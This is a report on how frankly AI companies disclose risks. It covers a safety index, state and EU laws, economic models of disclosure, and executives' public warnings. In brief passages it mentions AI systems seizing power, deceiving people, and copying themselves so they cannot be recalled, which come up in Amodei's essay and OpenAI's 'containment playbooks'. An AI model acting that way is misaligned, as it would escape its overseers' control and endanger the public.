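# How candidly AI companies speak about the risks of their products

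## What candour about AI risk means and where it shows

A small number of companies, which writers on AI policy call frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They also hold much of the evidence about what can go wrong with their models, because they run the tests, watch the systems in use and often hear first about accidents. The dangers range from chatbots that give harmful advice to extreme risk, the possibility that AI causes mass casualties, society-wide disruption or human extinction. Some of the companies' leaders have warned of catastrophe, while others say little about the risks or dismiss them.

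The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, five of them American, three Chinese and one French. A panel of experts does the grading twice a year for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The panel had praise or criticism for each company.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models and received the panel's highest grade for sharing information.
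- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models; the panel could not tell which internal body there can halt a release independently of the executives.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published a fuller safety framework, which is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.
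- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models; the panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.
- Mistral, of Paris, is the leading European developer, and its leaders consistently play down the gravest risks.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published no safety framework.
- Z.ai, also Chinese, has published none either, though the panel found it more open than its Chinese peers.
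- Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models; it too lacks a published framework, but it reports more openly than its peers on its models' tendency to misbehave.

### Candour and its look-alikes

A company is candid about a risk when it tells the public what it knows or believes about that risk, without understating or overstating it. A company's "belief" here means what its leaders and responsible staff conclude from their tests and reasoning, though they may well disagree with one another. When critics of the industry complain about a lack of candour, they usually mean that a company knows of a risk but stays silent or vague about it. A company can also fail to be candid by overstating a risk, as an invented case shows.

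Suppose a developer called Pellworth has trained a model that might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. After testing it, Pellworth's safety staff put the chance of a serious misuse within a year at one in ten. The chief executive accepts the estimate but conceals the risk by telling reporters that the model poses no meaningful danger. Now suppose that the staff and chief executive had instead put the chance at one in a hundred thousand, and the chief executive tells reporters that the model may be too dangerous for ordinary people to use, because alarming talk makes the product sound powerful and appeals to investors. This also lacks candour, because nobody at the company believes the risk is that high. Each statement would have been candid in the other case, so reporters could not tell from the statements alone whether Pellworth was being candid.

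Candour is judged by whether a company says what it believes, so a candid company can still be wrong about a danger or unaware of it. A developer that never tests for a hazard has no results to hide. The panel found, for instance, that xAI had no data on its models' ability to do AI research and development, so the company could not have reported how capable they were, however candid it was.

How much a company publishes is a poor guide to its candour. Disclosure is the release of specific information, such as a test result or an incident, and a developer can disclose a great deal without revealing how worried its own staff are. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, may run to hundreds of pages and still leave out whether the people who built the model expect harm. A developer can also be candid in a single sentence. Withholding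 some information is also proper. A laboratory that finds its model can explain how to make a nerve agent should disclose that finding but not the instructions.

Candour does not make a product safe. A company can describe a serious danger honestly and still release the model, or run a careful safety programme and hardly mention it. The Future of Life Institute's panel grades candour and safety separately. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control.

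People also tend to read support for regulation as a sign of candour. Four texts matter most here:

- The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets much the same duties and creates a state office to oversee them.
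- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes a step further, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain, and makes developers hire an independent auditor every year.
- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

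Support for safety regulation does not prove that a company is candid about risk. Anthropic backed SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, but a developer may back a law because it requires little that the developer does not already do. SB 53 itself includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made published frameworks an industry practice. Opposition is just as ambiguous, since a company that is frank about the risks may think a particular bill is badly drafted. Mistral signed the European code, yet its leaders continue to play down the risks that the code's safety chapter addresses. Even the index mixes candour with support for regulation to some extent, because its information-sharing grade includes an indicator for how a company engages with safety legislation.

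### Where companies speak about risk

Developers talk about danger in six main places, to different readers and under different penalties.

| Channel | Main readers | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches, interviews and essays | The public, journalists, customers, job applicants | Mostly reputation; California also bans some misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
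| System cards | Researchers, business customers, journalists, outside graders | Standing among experts; up to $1 million per violation in California if the card serves as the report that SB 53 requires |
| Safety frameworks | Regulators, policy analysts, the company's own staff | The same California penalty, which also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework |
| Incident reports | State officials for compulsory reports; the press, customers and victims for public ones | The same penalty for failing to report; embarrassment if outsiders find what a public account left out |
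| Submissions to lawmakers | Legislators, their staff, other lobbyists | Credibility; a deliberate lie to the United States Congress can be a crime |
| Investor filings | Shareholders, analysts, securities regulators | Shareholder lawsuits and regulators' penalties over material misstatements |

These penalties are limited. SB 53 treats a developer as large only if it and its affiliates together have yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Investor filings probably carry the greatest financial risk of the six, but a privately held company may not have to publish any.

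The second column matters as much as the third because candour concerns what a company tells the public, and the law sends some of the most revealing material to officials instead. Under SB 53, developers report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send it summaries, normally every three months, of what they conclude about catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. The act exempts both from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised digest of the incidents once a year, beginning in 2027. Similarly, signatories to the European code send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. There are decent reasons for this arrangement (an incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit), but it means a developer could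 be entirely open with officials while the public learns almost nothing.

SB 53 also lets developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. This is a sensible rule for candour, because readers at least know that something was removed.

### From the extinction statement to the calls for a pause

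On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on society-wide risks from AI, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of three of the nine companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

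The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of xAI. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) singled out Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, whose fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did sign. The press release mentions professors from Chinese universities among the signatories but no Chinese company.

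The statement put three chief executives on record as taking the danger of extinction seriously, and the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the names at least are genuine. But its candour was limited. It contains no probability, refers to no company's product and commits nobody to anything. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in ten or at one in ten thousand, if they thought that was enough to worry about. It therefore left open how seriously the three executives took the danger, and whether they thought their own next model would add to it.

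By 2025 the tone had become more optimistic, though the evidence for this is limited. Governments had certainly changed their vocabulary. The series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit was called the AI Action Summit when it reached Paris in February 2025. On the companies, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced that winter's AI Safety Index, quoted a reviewer who protested that "we are being told not to worry". One reviewer's complaint is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it fits with what the index's panel found the following summer. The panel described the public messaging of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as reassuring, and as inconsistent with their companies' commercial behaviour and approach to legislation.

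Warnings resumed in the first half of 2026, this time about models that already existed. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. In June the company released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The chief executives of all three companies had signed the 2023 statement on AI risk.

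The Future of Life Institute observed that the offers came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once on identical and verifiable terms, and no company committed to going first. No one defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it could end. David Krueger, a computer scientist who had initiated the 2023 statement and sat on the index's panel, welcomed the offers. But in comments that the institute published with the grades, he said that chief executives were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

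### What outsiders can see

Krueger assumes that the chief executives believe the risk is more urgent than they admit. He may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone outside the companies could confirm it. Judging candour requires comparing what a company says with what its leaders think, and outsiders can seldom find out what they think.

Part of the problem is ordinary secrecy. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where information is scarce. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. This should work reasonably well for facts, since an evaluator with access to a model can rerun a test to check the published score. But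 rerunning tests can't show whether a company's leaders mean what they say. Nor will the yearly audits in Illinois, which will examine whether developers comply with the law and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), begin in 2028 at the earliest.

Employees have a closer view of an AI company than outsiders do, though each sees only part of it and may have grievances. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later cited the letter's claim that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

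A company's conduct is also evidence of whether it means what it says about risk, though it is rarely conclusive. An executive who feared human extinction would offer to pause development if every rival did the same, but so would one who only wanted to look responsible, since neither has to act until all the rivals agree. An offer to stop alone would reveal far more, because an insincere executive would not accept such severe damage to the business. Contradictions between audiences are also informative, as when a company describes a danger to the public but omits it from what it tells investors. Still, a company that warns of catastrophe and then lobbies against a safety bill may either doubt its own warning or believe it and think the bill useless.

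## What economic theory predicts about disclosing dangers

Economists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and the buyer does not. They predict whether a seller will speak or stay silent from what it gains or loses by speaking. Their best-known result implies that firms will reveal their products' faults even when no law requires it.

### Why silence should give a seller away

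*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from no apples to 100, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to the label. If a label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers assume the worst that a seller's statement allows, so every seller with something better has a reason to say so.

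Suppose a seller with a good product and a seller with a bad one make the same vague statement. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer a price between what the two products are worth. The seller with the good product could get more by revealing its exact quality, and so reveals it. Buyers then know that only the seller with the bad product has a reason to stay vague. Grossman showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist that deals with each customer only once, the case where one would most expect a seller to get away with silence.

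Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but cannot lie about them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

Suppose, for example, that there are many AI developers and each knows how safe its own model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If every developer keeps quiet, buyers pay 50, so any developer above 50 gains by publishing its score. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. The average among the silent then falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

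If real developers were in this position, the public would need only a law against lying, and laws that compel disclosure, such as SB 53, would add nothing. But developers leave a great deal unsaid. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. Many of the index's questions concern matters such as training data and energy use, so the scores are only a rough guide to silence about danger. Still, if buyers assumed the worst whenever a company withheld information, companies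 would have disclosed far more.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

One reason is that disclosure can be expensive. A developer that publishes a test result may have to pay for further tests to support it, and may help rivals copy its methods or show attackers a weakness. Suppose these costs total 10 on the same scale, so a firm with safety x gets x − 10 by publishing. If every firm below x stays silent, the silent firms average x/2, and buyers pay them that amount. The firm on the boundary does equally well either way, so x − 10 = x/2, which gives x = 20. A firm with a score of 15 would get 5 by publishing and 10 by staying silent, so it stays silent.

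*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two results by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia. In 1983 he showed that this threshold rises with the cost of disclosure, and in 1990 that it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise result does the firm more harm. The later result matters for AI, where tests for dangerous behaviour are often hard to interpret. Suppose a test is so unreliable that buyers move their estimate only halfway from 50 to the published score. They then pay 75 after a score of 100 and 25 after a score of 0. With the same disclosure cost of 10, every firm that scores below 40 stays silent, twice as many as before.

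Buyers may also doubt whether the firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can hold back information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings because some managers have no information, so investors cannot treat every silence as concealment. Suppose that disclosure is free but one developer in four has never run the relevant test. Developers that have run it now stay silent if they score below about 33. Half of the silent developers never tested and have an average safety of 50, and half are hiding scores that average about 17, so buyers pay about 33 for a silent developer's product. Developers with poor results can therefore pass as ones that never tested. AI companies do sometimes lack such information, as xAI's missing data on AI research showed.

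Then there are buyers who simply don't notice that a firm has kept quiet. Suppose that every firm has tested its model, that disclosure is free, and that 40 per cent of buyers assume a silent firm is average and pay it 50. The other 60 per cent work out the truth and pay x/2. A silent firm therefore earns 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × x/2 per buyer, or 20 + 0.3x. Setting this equal to x gives a threshold of about 29. The inattentive buyers pay 50 for products whose average safety is about 14. (The 40 per cent is invented, though experimenters have tested in laboratories how people read silence.)

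If only 20 per cent of buyers were inattentive, the threshold would fall to about 17. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* obtains a similar result for financial markets, where firms withhold less when investors are more likely to be informed. The transparency scores fit this pattern too. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses, whose customers can afford to have staff read the documents, disclosed considerably more than the rest. But there were only four such companies, and they may differ from the others in many ways.

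Small obstacles add up. With both the disclosure cost of 10 and the 40 per cent of inattentive buyers, the condition becomes x − 10 = 20 + 0.3x. Firms below about 43, more than four in ten, stay silent, even though nobody has lied and most buyers are perfectly rational.

A developer that publishes a lot can still be selective. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a company has run 30 safety tests and knows that readers will look at only five, it can lead with its five best results, and even a sceptical reader learns little about how bad the other 25 were. This could well happen with long system cards, since many readers will probably stop at the summary.

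Legal liability can discourage or encourage disclosure. If a company writes that its chatbot may encourage self-harm, and a user later harms himself, his family's lawyers can quote the warning to show that the company knew of the danger. But the same warning may protect the company if a court decides that it told users enough. Fear of being sued acts as an additional disclosure cost, while a penalty for silence has the opposite effect. In the example with a disclosure cost of 10 and attentive buyers, an expected penalty of 5 for staying silent would lower the threshold from 20 to 10. SB 53's fines are too small to change the threshold much.

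Liability may even discourage a company from looking for dangers. If a company faces no penalty for knowing about a danger and the test is cheap, it should always run the test, because it can hide a bad result. But if courts punish a company more severely for releasing a product it knew was dangerous, the company has a reason not to test. A law that requires disclosure but not testing would discourage testing further.

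Compulsory disclosure has other weaknesses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers rules about training data, describes three gaps: between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires, between those requirements and their enforcement, and between the published information and any change in developers' practices or the public's understanding. The third gap is the problem of inattentive buyers again, because a law can't make anyone read what a firm publishes.

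### Cheap claims and costly signals

Unravelling concerns facts that somebody can check. Much of what executives say about AI risk is more like a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, an example from Grossman. The patient can't verify this claim even after treatment, and a mediocre doctor can make it just as easily. Statements that a company takes safety seriously or that AI might kill everyone have the same defect. If speakers benefit from being believed, both sincere and insincere ones will make such statements, so hearing one should not change a listener's opinion very much.

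When a speaker and a listener want the same outcome, a statement can be credible even if making it requires no sacrifice. Air traffic controllers believe a pilot who reports low fuel because they and the pilot both want the aircraft to land safely. A company and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they are much less likely to agree on how much profit the company should give up to avoid one.

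Actions are more informative when an insincere company would lose too much by imitating them. Economists call such an action a costly signal. In the standard example, which Michael Spence described in 1973, talented workers use higher education to show employers their talent. A degree can show talent even if the student learns nothing useful, as long as less talented people find it harder to get one.

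An expensive safety measure is evidence of caution only if a careless developer would not find it worth the money. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth 30 to a developer, and that an independent audit costs a careful developer 10 and a careless one 40, because the careless one would have to repair whatever the auditors found. Only the careful developer will pay for the audit, so the public learns something from its decision to pay. If the auditors were lenient and the careless developer could pass for 20, both would pay, and the public could not use the certificate to tell them apart. If the audit cost 40 for everyone, neither would pay. When a company advertises how much it spends on safety, it is therefore useful to ask whether a less careful company could have done the same for the same money.

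Grossman's remedy for claims that nobody can check was a warranty on an outcome that everybody can see. A lawyer who cannot prove his skill can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A lawyer who wins nine cases in ten would earn an average of $9,100 a case under this offer. One who wins two in ten would earn only $2,800, so he would prefer a flat fee of, say, $5,000.

An AI company could similarly promise to compensate anyone its model harms, and for everyday harms this would be fairly convincing. Misuse complicates this, because Grossman assumed that customers cannot affect the chance of a failure, and an AI company's customers can. For extreme risks, where the public most needs a reliable signal, a warranty is close to worthless, because a company that had caused mass casualties could not pay for them and extinction would leave no one to compensate.

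### Who pays for a warning

An admission against interest is a statement that could lose the speaker money, customers or legal protection. Listeners often give a company credit for one because that risk makes it more credible. Whether warnings about AI qualify, as they appear to, depends on how they affect sales, which is not obvious.

Suppose that Pellworth, the invented developer, is one of five equal firms that together sell 100 units a year. Its chief executive warns that AI in general is dangerous, and the market shrinks by a tenth, so each firm sells 18 units instead of 20. The warning is an admission against interest because it reduces Pellworth's own sales, although its four rivals bear four-fifths of the total loss. Now suppose the chief executive adds that Pellworth is the only careful developer, and that this raises its share of the smaller market from 20 to 25 per cent. The warning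 about AI then serves as an advertisement, because Pellworth sells 22.5 units, more than before the speech, while its rivals drop to about 17 each.

AI companies share a reputation, so they have a reason to discourage one another from frightening the public. The shared reputation also gives a careful company an honest commercial reason to want strict rules for everyone, because it would lose customers too if a rival had an accident. A commercial motive is therefore not always evidence of insincerity.

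A company's warning about its own product seems more credible, because rivals do not share the damage, but how credible it is depends on the danger. When Anthropic announced how well its Mythos system could attack software, it was describing both a serious hazard and a skill that security teams would pay for. This overlap makes critics' charges of fear-mongering plausible, whether or not they are true. A report that a chatbot deceives its users, or fails to recognise a suicidal teenager, has no such appeal, and deserves more credit as an admission.

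### Rules that cost rivals more

A company may also warn the public because it wants a law. A firm may support a burden on its whole industry because the burden hurts its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. The larger firm may welcome the rule if it drives the smaller one out of business or deters new ones from starting. A firm that already complies has a similar advantage over those that do not, whatever their size.

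How well this explanation fits depends on the details of the bill. SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a safety framework, so that requirement would be a poor way to hinder start-ups. It could still inconvenience a large rival that had never written a framework.

People who support a rule out of self-interest are often joined by people who sincerely believe in it. The economist Bruce Yandle named this coalition "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. In parts of the United States, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers made money from the same bans, which closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists' moral argument was one that politicians could repeat in public.

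In AI policy, campaigners who fear extinction resemble the Baptists, and large developers have an opportunity to act as the bootleggers. But a single developer can be both. Some of its staff may fear the technology while its lobbyists see that a licensing rule would benefit the company, and the chief executive may share both views. A bootlegger's support does not make a rule bad. Who profited from Sunday alcohol bans had no bearing on whether they reduced the harm from drinking, and the same is true of safety audits.

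### Where AI markets break the assumptions

The greatest problem with applying the unravelling argument to AI is that it requires buyers to pay for the quality being disclosed. AI customers pay mainly for what a model can do, and much of the danger falls on people who are not customers. A firm that uses a model to write software has little reason to pay more because the model refuses to help terrorists. Suppose that buyers in the earlier example paid only a fifth as much for each point of safety. The safest firm would receive 20 for publishing its perfect score and lose 10 to the cost of disclosure. The remaining 10 is exactly what buyers would pay a silent firm if every firm were silent, so even the safest firm would gain nothing by publishing, and no firm would disclose even though every buyer was paying attention.

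Grossman also assumed that the seller knows the quality of the product and that anyone can easily check the seller's claims afterwards. No developer knows the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe, and its staff's estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. Waiting would not settle the disagreement, because an executive who puts the risk at one in ten may have been right even if nothing happens.

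Grossman's model assumes that sellers cannot lie, but the law only partly prevents AI companies from doing so. California forbids some misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but in most places an executive who offers an opinion about the distant future takes little legal risk. Developers also address customers, investors, recruits and regulators at the same time, and these audiences want to hear different things. Claiming that a model is immensely powerful may attract an investor and alarm a regulator, so it is unclear what the "worst" reading of a company's silence would be.

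These assumptions are closest to true when a business customer wants to know how often a model gives wrong answers, because the customer cares about the result and can repeat the test. They are least realistic for extreme risks. Economic theory therefore predicts that companies will disclose ordinary faults more readily than catastrophic ones, and that what they say about catastrophe will be harder to believe.

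### Telling the motives apart

A company that warns of catastrophe may believe what it says, may be advertising, or may want a law that suits it. These motives can coexist, so any single observation is limited evidence of which are present. In the table below, "expected" means that the observation is likely given the motive, "possible" means that it is compatible with the motive, and "unlikely" means that it counts against the motive. The first five rows each fit more than one motive, so they prove little on their own. Sincerity best explains the next three, and the last row would be strong evidence against sincerity.

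| Observation | The warning is sincere | The warning is marketing | The company wants favourable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders warn that AI in general could cause a catastrophe | Expected | Expected, if danger makes the product sound powerful | Expected |
| Warnings arrive together with new products | Expected, since new models bring new test results | Expected | Possible |
| The company reports a dangerous skill that customers also want | Expected | Expected | Possible |
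| It supports a rule whose demands it already meets | Possible | Possible, as a badge of responsibility | Expected |
| Warnings grow louder while a bill is pending and then fade | Possible, since lawmakers ask for views | Unlikely | Expected |
| It volunteers a fault in its own product that appeals to nobody | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| It supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals | Expected, if it thinks the rule would work | Unlikely | Unlikely |
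| It holds back a profitable model while rivals release theirs | Expected, if the danger is serious | Unlikely, beyond a short and well-publicised delay | Unlikely |
| Its leaders privately think the danger smaller than they say in public | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |

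## What the companies and their leaders say in public

AI executives' statements about catastrophe are easy to look up but harder to compare fairly across nine companies, because some leaders give interviews constantly and others hardly speak in public. It helps to ask the same questions about each company: whether it names extreme risks, whether its leaders do, how specific they are, and whether the message has changed.

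The quotations that the Future of Life Institute gave the graders of its July 2026 AI Safety Index are a useful starting point. The institute looked for frequent, specific and prominent statements about catastrophe in company blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements. It assessed system cards and safety frameworks separately, so a company that discusses extreme risk only in those documents may seem less open about it than it is. The institute also has its own position, since it is behind a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But it gives sources for most of the quotations, so readers can check those.

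The table draws mainly on that evidence and adds what leaders said later in 2026.

| Company | Does the company name extreme risks? | Do its leaders? | How specific are they? | Has the message changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, often | Yes, often | Named dangers, some with dates or odds | More urgent in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes | Policy papers are more concrete than Altman's speeches | Altman moved from alarm to optimism, then backed a slowdown |
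| Google DeepMind | Mostly through its leaders' interviews | Hassabis and Legg do; Google's chief executive does not | Named dangers, no odds | Little |
| Meta | More than it used to | Occasionally | Bioweapons and hacking, mostly in general terms | Yes, after a change of leadership in 2025 |
| xAI | No | Musk does | Odds of 10 to 20 per cent, for AI in general | Little since 2014 |
| Mistral | Rarely | They dismiss them | Gives reasons for the dismissal | No |
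| DeepSeek | No | The chief executive rarely speaks | One researcher has warned about jobs and society | Slightly more open |
| Z.ai | Rarely | Yes | The chief executive signed a call for a ban | Leaders have become more active |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely | Rarely | Not at all | No sign of it |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the companies that speak most consistently about extreme risk. In 2023 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warned the United States Congress that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. In 2025 he spoke of threats to "the lives of millions of people" from misuse and from AI acting on its own, and said AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Dates make a warning easier to check, though not always by much. The period he gave for bioweapons ended in the summer of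 2026, but the warning is still hard to judge right or wrong because it was about what AI "could" enable.

Amodei's longest public discussion of the subject is his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* gave the essay's length as 19,000 words and highlighted three of the dangers it describes: AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons.

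The Future of Life Institute, in its note on this essay, reports that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25 per cent. The institute does not give a period or say what he counts as catastrophic, which could range from an attack that kills thousands to extinction. Amodei was more precise about capability in a podcast interview, where he said he was 90 to 95 per cent certain that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years.

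By September Amodei no longer wanted to give a figure for the danger. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he said a fixed percentage makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. Cooperativa's Spanish-language *CEO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told CBS the chance of something bad happening is very low if people build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way.

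Amodei's statement is reasonable, but it omits how likely he thinks people are to choose the right path, which is the number listeners most need. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent on the right path and 50 per cent on the wrong one. The overall risk is then about 7 per cent if the world has a 90 per cent chance of choosing well, and about 40 per cent if it has a 20 per cent chance. His statement is consistent with either figure. One of his employees, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI behave as its developers intend, has been more forthcoming. International Business Times reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Few executives have given an estimate that specifies an event, a date and a probability.

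The January essay also drew a complaint that it was too mild. In it, Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he defined as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, welcomed much of the essay but read its message as saying that AI might kill everyone and that people should be careful not to say so too plainly. His complaint about tone has some merit, but a reader who finished the essay would know that Amodei considers an AI takeover possible, which is more than most of his competitors' writing conveys.

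Sam Altman's statements about AI have changed more than Amodei's. In 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he wrote a blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to require licences and outside audits. In his 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected living through runaway AI progress to feel "impressive but manageable" because society adapts quickly. The same year he told Congress that making developers seek government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which collected these remarks, calls his later tone "slightly more optimistic", which seems to understate the change.

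Altman may have changed his mind after ten years of working on AI. His statements may also have changed because he had no AI product to sell in 2015 and had one of the world's most popular by 2025. The statements alone don't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's written documents softened less than its chief executive's public statements. In November 2025 the company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. Its 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed that governments prepare "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and "cannot be easily recalled". At a summit in India in 2026, Altman predicted that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He added that "we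 probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which would mean building superintelligence before knowing how to govern it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

At Google, the disagreement is between Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Hassabis said in 2023 that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He has since called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous" and said it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Shane Legg, his co-founder, has expressed similar views. Pichai told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In 2026 he spoke of risk mainly in terms of unequal access and changing jobs. The Future of Life Institute concludes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks, while Google's do not.

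People who call Google candid about catastrophe usually have Hassabis in mind. Pichai may be less worried, or he may leave the subject to the specialists. But he outranks Hassabis, so an investor or a minister could fairly take his words as the company's position.

Meta used to be the clearest dissenter among the large American companies. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its then chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, offered the strongest counter-argument to worries about extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a "moral panic". Zuckerberg himself was less dismissive. In a 2024 podcast interview, he said that concern about bioweapons made sense and that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company gaining very powerful AI. But he called deception by AI one of the "longer-term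 theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on risks already visible.

In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI leadership. Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer, and LeCun left that November. The institute now sees more emphasis on catastrophic risk at Meta, largely because the company's revised safety framework covers more of it. Before he joined Meta, Wang warned in a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt of superintelligent systems "enabling rogue actors to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure". Since joining, he has talked about responsibility in more commercial language, saying that people will not trust Meta with a personal AI that knows them intimately unless the company behaves responsibly.

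The institute also removed LeCun's statement from its summary of Meta because he had left the company. The rule is sensible, but it means a company's recorded message can change when someone resigns, even if no one who stays has changed their mind.

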